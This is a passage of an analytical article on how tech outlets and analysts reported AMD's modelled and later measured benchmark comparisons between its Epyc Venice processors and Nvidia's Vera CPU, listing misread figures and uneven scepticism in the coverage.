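"Indirectly" means that the outlet called Vera's result an estimate or a product of AMD's models but did not say that AMD had no Vera chip to test.

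AMD's publications explain part of this pattern. Its June post calls the Vera figures modelled but doesn't mention Grace or the factor of 1.63, which appear only in the separate method document. Tom's Hardware and Overclock3D described both, so their writers had evidently read that document. Mujtaba's list of the six tests matches the wording of the post, and TweakTown took its quotations from the post. TechSpot linked to the method document but wrote only that AMD had used Phoronix's figures for its "Venice projections", when AMD had used them to estimate Vera.

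### Cautious and less cautious reports

Tom's Hardware told readers beneath its headline to "Mind the footnotes on this one", and it explained the power limit and the estimates before listing the tests. It also quoted AMD's admission that the results were a "directional comparison". One reader replied in the comments that people should mind the footnotes on Vera's results too. The same reader pointed out that Phoronix had tested a single Vera while AMD's model assumes two per server, a problem that none of the eight reports mentioned.

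HotHardware accepted AMD's argument for comparing whole racks but called the comparisons "plausible, but not real-world". It trusted AMD to know how fast Venice would be, but noted AMD's incentive to make a competitor look slow. It was most convinced by the argument that Epyc processors run existing x86 software, and that argument doesn't depend on any of the estimates.

Overclock3D was less consistent. In a single subheading, it described the results as "Guesswork based on guesswork" and then wrote that AMD "paints a clear picture".

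PCMag based its story on Tom's Hardware's report and kept the main caveats. It added that buyers cannot use a rack estimate to predict how one chip or one core will perform. tbreak's *AMD Venice vs Nvidia Vera* then credited PCMag when it told readers in the Gulf that the numbers were "estimates, not measured benchmarks".

The German site Hardwareluxx ran Schilling's article under the headline *AMD: Venice ist schneller als NVIDIAs Vera-CPU* ("AMD: Venice is faster than Nvidia's Vera CPU"). The headline gives no number and doesn't mention racks, so readers would naturally take it as a statement about the two chips.

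Wccftech and TweakTown led with the size of AMD's claimed win. In a Wccftech subheading, Mujtaba described AMD's processors as "Destroying" both Vera and Intel's Xeon. The article mentioned that AMD modelled a 100 kW rack, but it also described what AMD used "for testing" and introduced the estimates with "In the test results". TweakTown opened with "new performance benchmarks" and did not mention the power limit or that Vera's performance was estimated until its third paragraph. It did not say that AMD had also projected Venice's speed.

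DataCenterNews stays close to AMD's text and attributes each claim to AMD. It includes no outside view and mentions none of the weaknesses that Tom's Hardware found in the benchmark method.

### Errors in the June reports

TweakTown made the most misleading error when it credited the 256-core Venice with 27% better performance per core than Vera. AMD's method document gives that figure for a 64-core model, which AMD expected to do slightly less total work than Vera. TweakTown's readers would have expected one processor to offer both the 3.3-fold rack throughput and the faster cores.

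TweakTown's headline phrase "Over 3X faster" also applied the rack result to the processor. The single-chip ratio is 4.65 in AMD's model and 2.24 in the later SPEC scores. The article attributed the 3.3 ratio to the number of cores in a rack, more than 36,000 against 22,500, but those counts come from AMD's separate density comparison, not the 100 kW model.

Mujtaba described AMD's per-core estimates as "single-threaded performance", although they are for fully loaded servers. AMD's heading for the estimates, "Threaded Performance", was easy to misread, and DataCenterNews also wrote of "single-threaded and per-core performance". Mujtaba's article also calls Nvidia's chip "Verano", which is the name of a future AMD processor.

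HotHardware described the 2.37-fold rack result for Turin as performance per watt, which fits the arithmetic but isn't AMD's label. It also overstated the claim for Venice, writing that the chip would increase the lead to 330%; a rack that does 3.3 times the work is ahead by 230%. TechSpot correctly gave the figure as "330% of" Vera's performance.

HotHardware also wrote that the May comparisons used a 64-core Epyc rather than the 128-core model, but TechPowerUp's list of the processors in that review includes the 128-core Epyc 9755.

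Two other mistakes matter less. Overclock3D gave the power budget as 10 kW in one place, though it correctly gave Venice's gain over Turin as 39% (3.30 ÷ 2.37 = 1.39). Tom's Hardware called SPEC CPU 2017 the "topline result", but it is one of the six tests behind the 3.3 in the headline.

### Nvidia's test in May

Nvidia had chosen the conditions for the Phoronix review two weeks earlier, so the coverage of that review shows whether the press held both companies to the same standard. The comparison is imperfect because Nvidia let an outside tester run only certain programs, but on a real chip, while AMD chose its programs freely and ran none of them on Vera.

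Tom's Hardware was sceptical in both May and June. Its May headline was about Nvidia's "restricted access", and in June it described the Vera results as "curated by Nvidia" and criticised AMD's method in detail. HotHardware urged caution in May, and in June it called both companies' numbers curated. TechSpot raised both objections in one subheading, which contrasted an "Nvidia-controlled benchmark" with AMD's "internal performance calculations". It also wrote that Vera had outclassed Xeon and Epyc "across most workloads", but Vera had not won most of the tests outright. PCMag more accurately wrote "several tests".

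Wccftech's coverage favored whichever company had news. In May, Mujtaba wrote that Vera "Outperforms AMD EPYC & Intel Xeon", and two weeks later that Turin "Already Crushes" Vera. The June article was harder on Nvidia's evidence than on AMD's. Mujtaba pointed out that the Phoronix tests were run "under NVIDIA's observation" and lacked power data, but wrote that AMD was showing the advantages of x86 "in full force" with its internal benchmarks, which also lacked power data.

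### The July launch

At the launch, Tom's Hardware contrasted AMD's "concrete benchmarks" with the "extrapolated performance" of a few weeks earlier. It printed the raw scores from AMD's footnotes so readers could check the 1.7-fold gain on TPCx-AI. It also warned that AMD had published only combined scores for the database and agent tests, and that these might hide weak results.

The headline of the same article contains an error similar to TweakTown's in June. It lists the 256-core Epyc 9996 as "20% over Nvidia Vera", but that is AMD's per-core figure for a 96-core chip. The article's text has the figure with the correct chip.

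A day later, Tom's Hardware examined the comparison with Vera in more detail in *AMD exec was 'very happy' to see Nvidia's Vera performance results*. It said that AMD had "stacked the deck", as Nvidia had with its first Vera results, and that Vera "could never win" a throughput contest against a chip with so many more threads. It also said that SPEC's "estimated" label did not mean these scores were guesses.

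The article then corrected AMD where AMD was right. It put the per-core lead at 18.8% instead of 20%, because it divided two rounded numbers, 6.3 and 5.3. The full scores give AMD's figure:

(1,210 ÷ 192) ÷ (925 ÷ 176) = 1.20

In the comments, a reader compared the 20% with the 96-core chip's power rating, which was 33% above Vera's in that test, and concluded that the AMD chip was less efficient. But the 20% is a per-core figure, while the power rating covers the whole processor. When whole processors are compared, the two deliver about the same performance per watt.

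*AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera With 20% Faster Single-Core* (Mujtaba, 2026) again presents a throughput score as the speed of a single core. Wccftech's June headline began with "AMD Says", but this July headline states the result as fact, even though AMD ran the Venice tests itself. The article also mentions a promised improvement of over 80% in "performance & efficiency", while AMD's sales document for the launch claims only 1.5 times the performance per watt.

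Other outlets gave the Vera comparison less prominence. HotHardware's *AMD Announces EPYC 9006 CPUs, Instinct MI400X GPUs, And More* (Killian, 2026) summarized the event as AMD's claim to the fastest CPU, the fastest GPU and the best rack-scale hardware. TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* (Amir, 2026) had a more useful headline for buyers, warning up front that the full range of processors would not ship until 2027.

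AMD published more detail in a white paper in September. Tom's Hardware's *AMD shares first official benchmarks for EPYC 'Venice' CPUs, targets Nvidia* again told readers to check the footnotes, this time because AMD had mixed data from different sources and, in some cases, different major versions of the GCC compiler. The site had already called the June estimates "first official benchmarks", which blurs the distinction it drew in July. TweakTown opened its September report with a lead over Vera of "up to 3.4 times" and left the 2.24-fold SPEC result for the summary.

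### What the analysts made of it

Among the trade analysts, Futurum Group examined the June claim most closely. It called the claim a core-density result on workloads "chosen to reward core density" and wrote that AMD had picked "the Intel chip that loses". It also asked whether the 3.3 figure would survive "contact with shipping silicon". The firm discloses that it works with many technology companies, including some covered in its article, and that it used AI in writing the article.

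Futurum wrote that AMD's 3.30-fold lead follows "almost directly" from the number of cores, but the extra cores account for only a factor of 2.08. The rest depends on AMD's estimate of Vera's speed, which Futurum did not examine.

After the launch, analysts were more interested in whether AMD could deliver than in its benchmark ratios. *The Rackscale AI System Roadmaps That AMD Is Using To Chase Money* (Prickett Morgan, 2026), published on The Next Platform, called AMD's roadmaps "absolutely trustworthy" after the company had spent a decade rebuilding its reputation. Trust in a company's delivery dates is a weak reason to accept its estimate of a competitor's speed. The article also repeats AMD's claim of 1.8 times Turin's performance per socket but attributes it to "SPEC integer 2006", while AMD's figure comes from the 2017 suite.

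Prickett Morgan was more critical of AMD's market figures. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had said the company had 46% of x86 server revenue. Prickett Morgan pointed out that this figure leaves out Arm processors such as Grace, which he said now make up about half of all server revenue. If so, AMD's share of the whole market is closer to a quarter.

In SiliconANGLE's *AMD calls its shot, but the real race is engineering velocity* (2026), the analyst Dave Vellante noted that AMD had claimed "outright leadership", although he had expected it to aim for a strong second place. He set out to separate benchmark claims from "production reality", and argued that the company that improves its whole platform fastest would probably win, regardless of which has the best benchmark on the day of a keynote. His argument is as much about AMD's GPUs and software as about Venice, and it does not settle the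 comparison with Vera.

### The missing comparison

No outlet appears to have compared the June projection with the July scores. Tom's Hardware covered both, and in July it calculated that the 256-core Venice scores 4.04 points per core, compared with about 5.3 for Vera. It told readers that this number was not important as a comparison with Nvidia. But the number contradicted AMD's assumption, in the June model behind the 3.3 figure, that the Venice core was the faster of the two.

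AMD's Ravi Kuppuswamy told reporters that the company had expected a lead of at least 10% per core and had found 20%. The expectation is close to June's projection of 11% for the 96-core chip. The throughput lead per server, however, had fallen from about 3.4 times in AMD's SPEC estimate to 2.24 times on the newer suite. Tom's Hardware reported Kuppuswamy's remark about the per-core lead but did not mention the throughput figure.

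Tom's Hardware reported that in the September results, Venice scored 2.37 times as high as the Xeon 6980P and 2.24 times as high as Vera on SPEC CPU 2026. These ratios put Vera about 6% ahead of the Xeon. In AMD's June figures for the older suite, the Xeon server was about 72% ahead of the Vera server. The change of suite and compiler could explain some of that reversal, but a reporter with both sets of figures had good reason to ask AMD about it.
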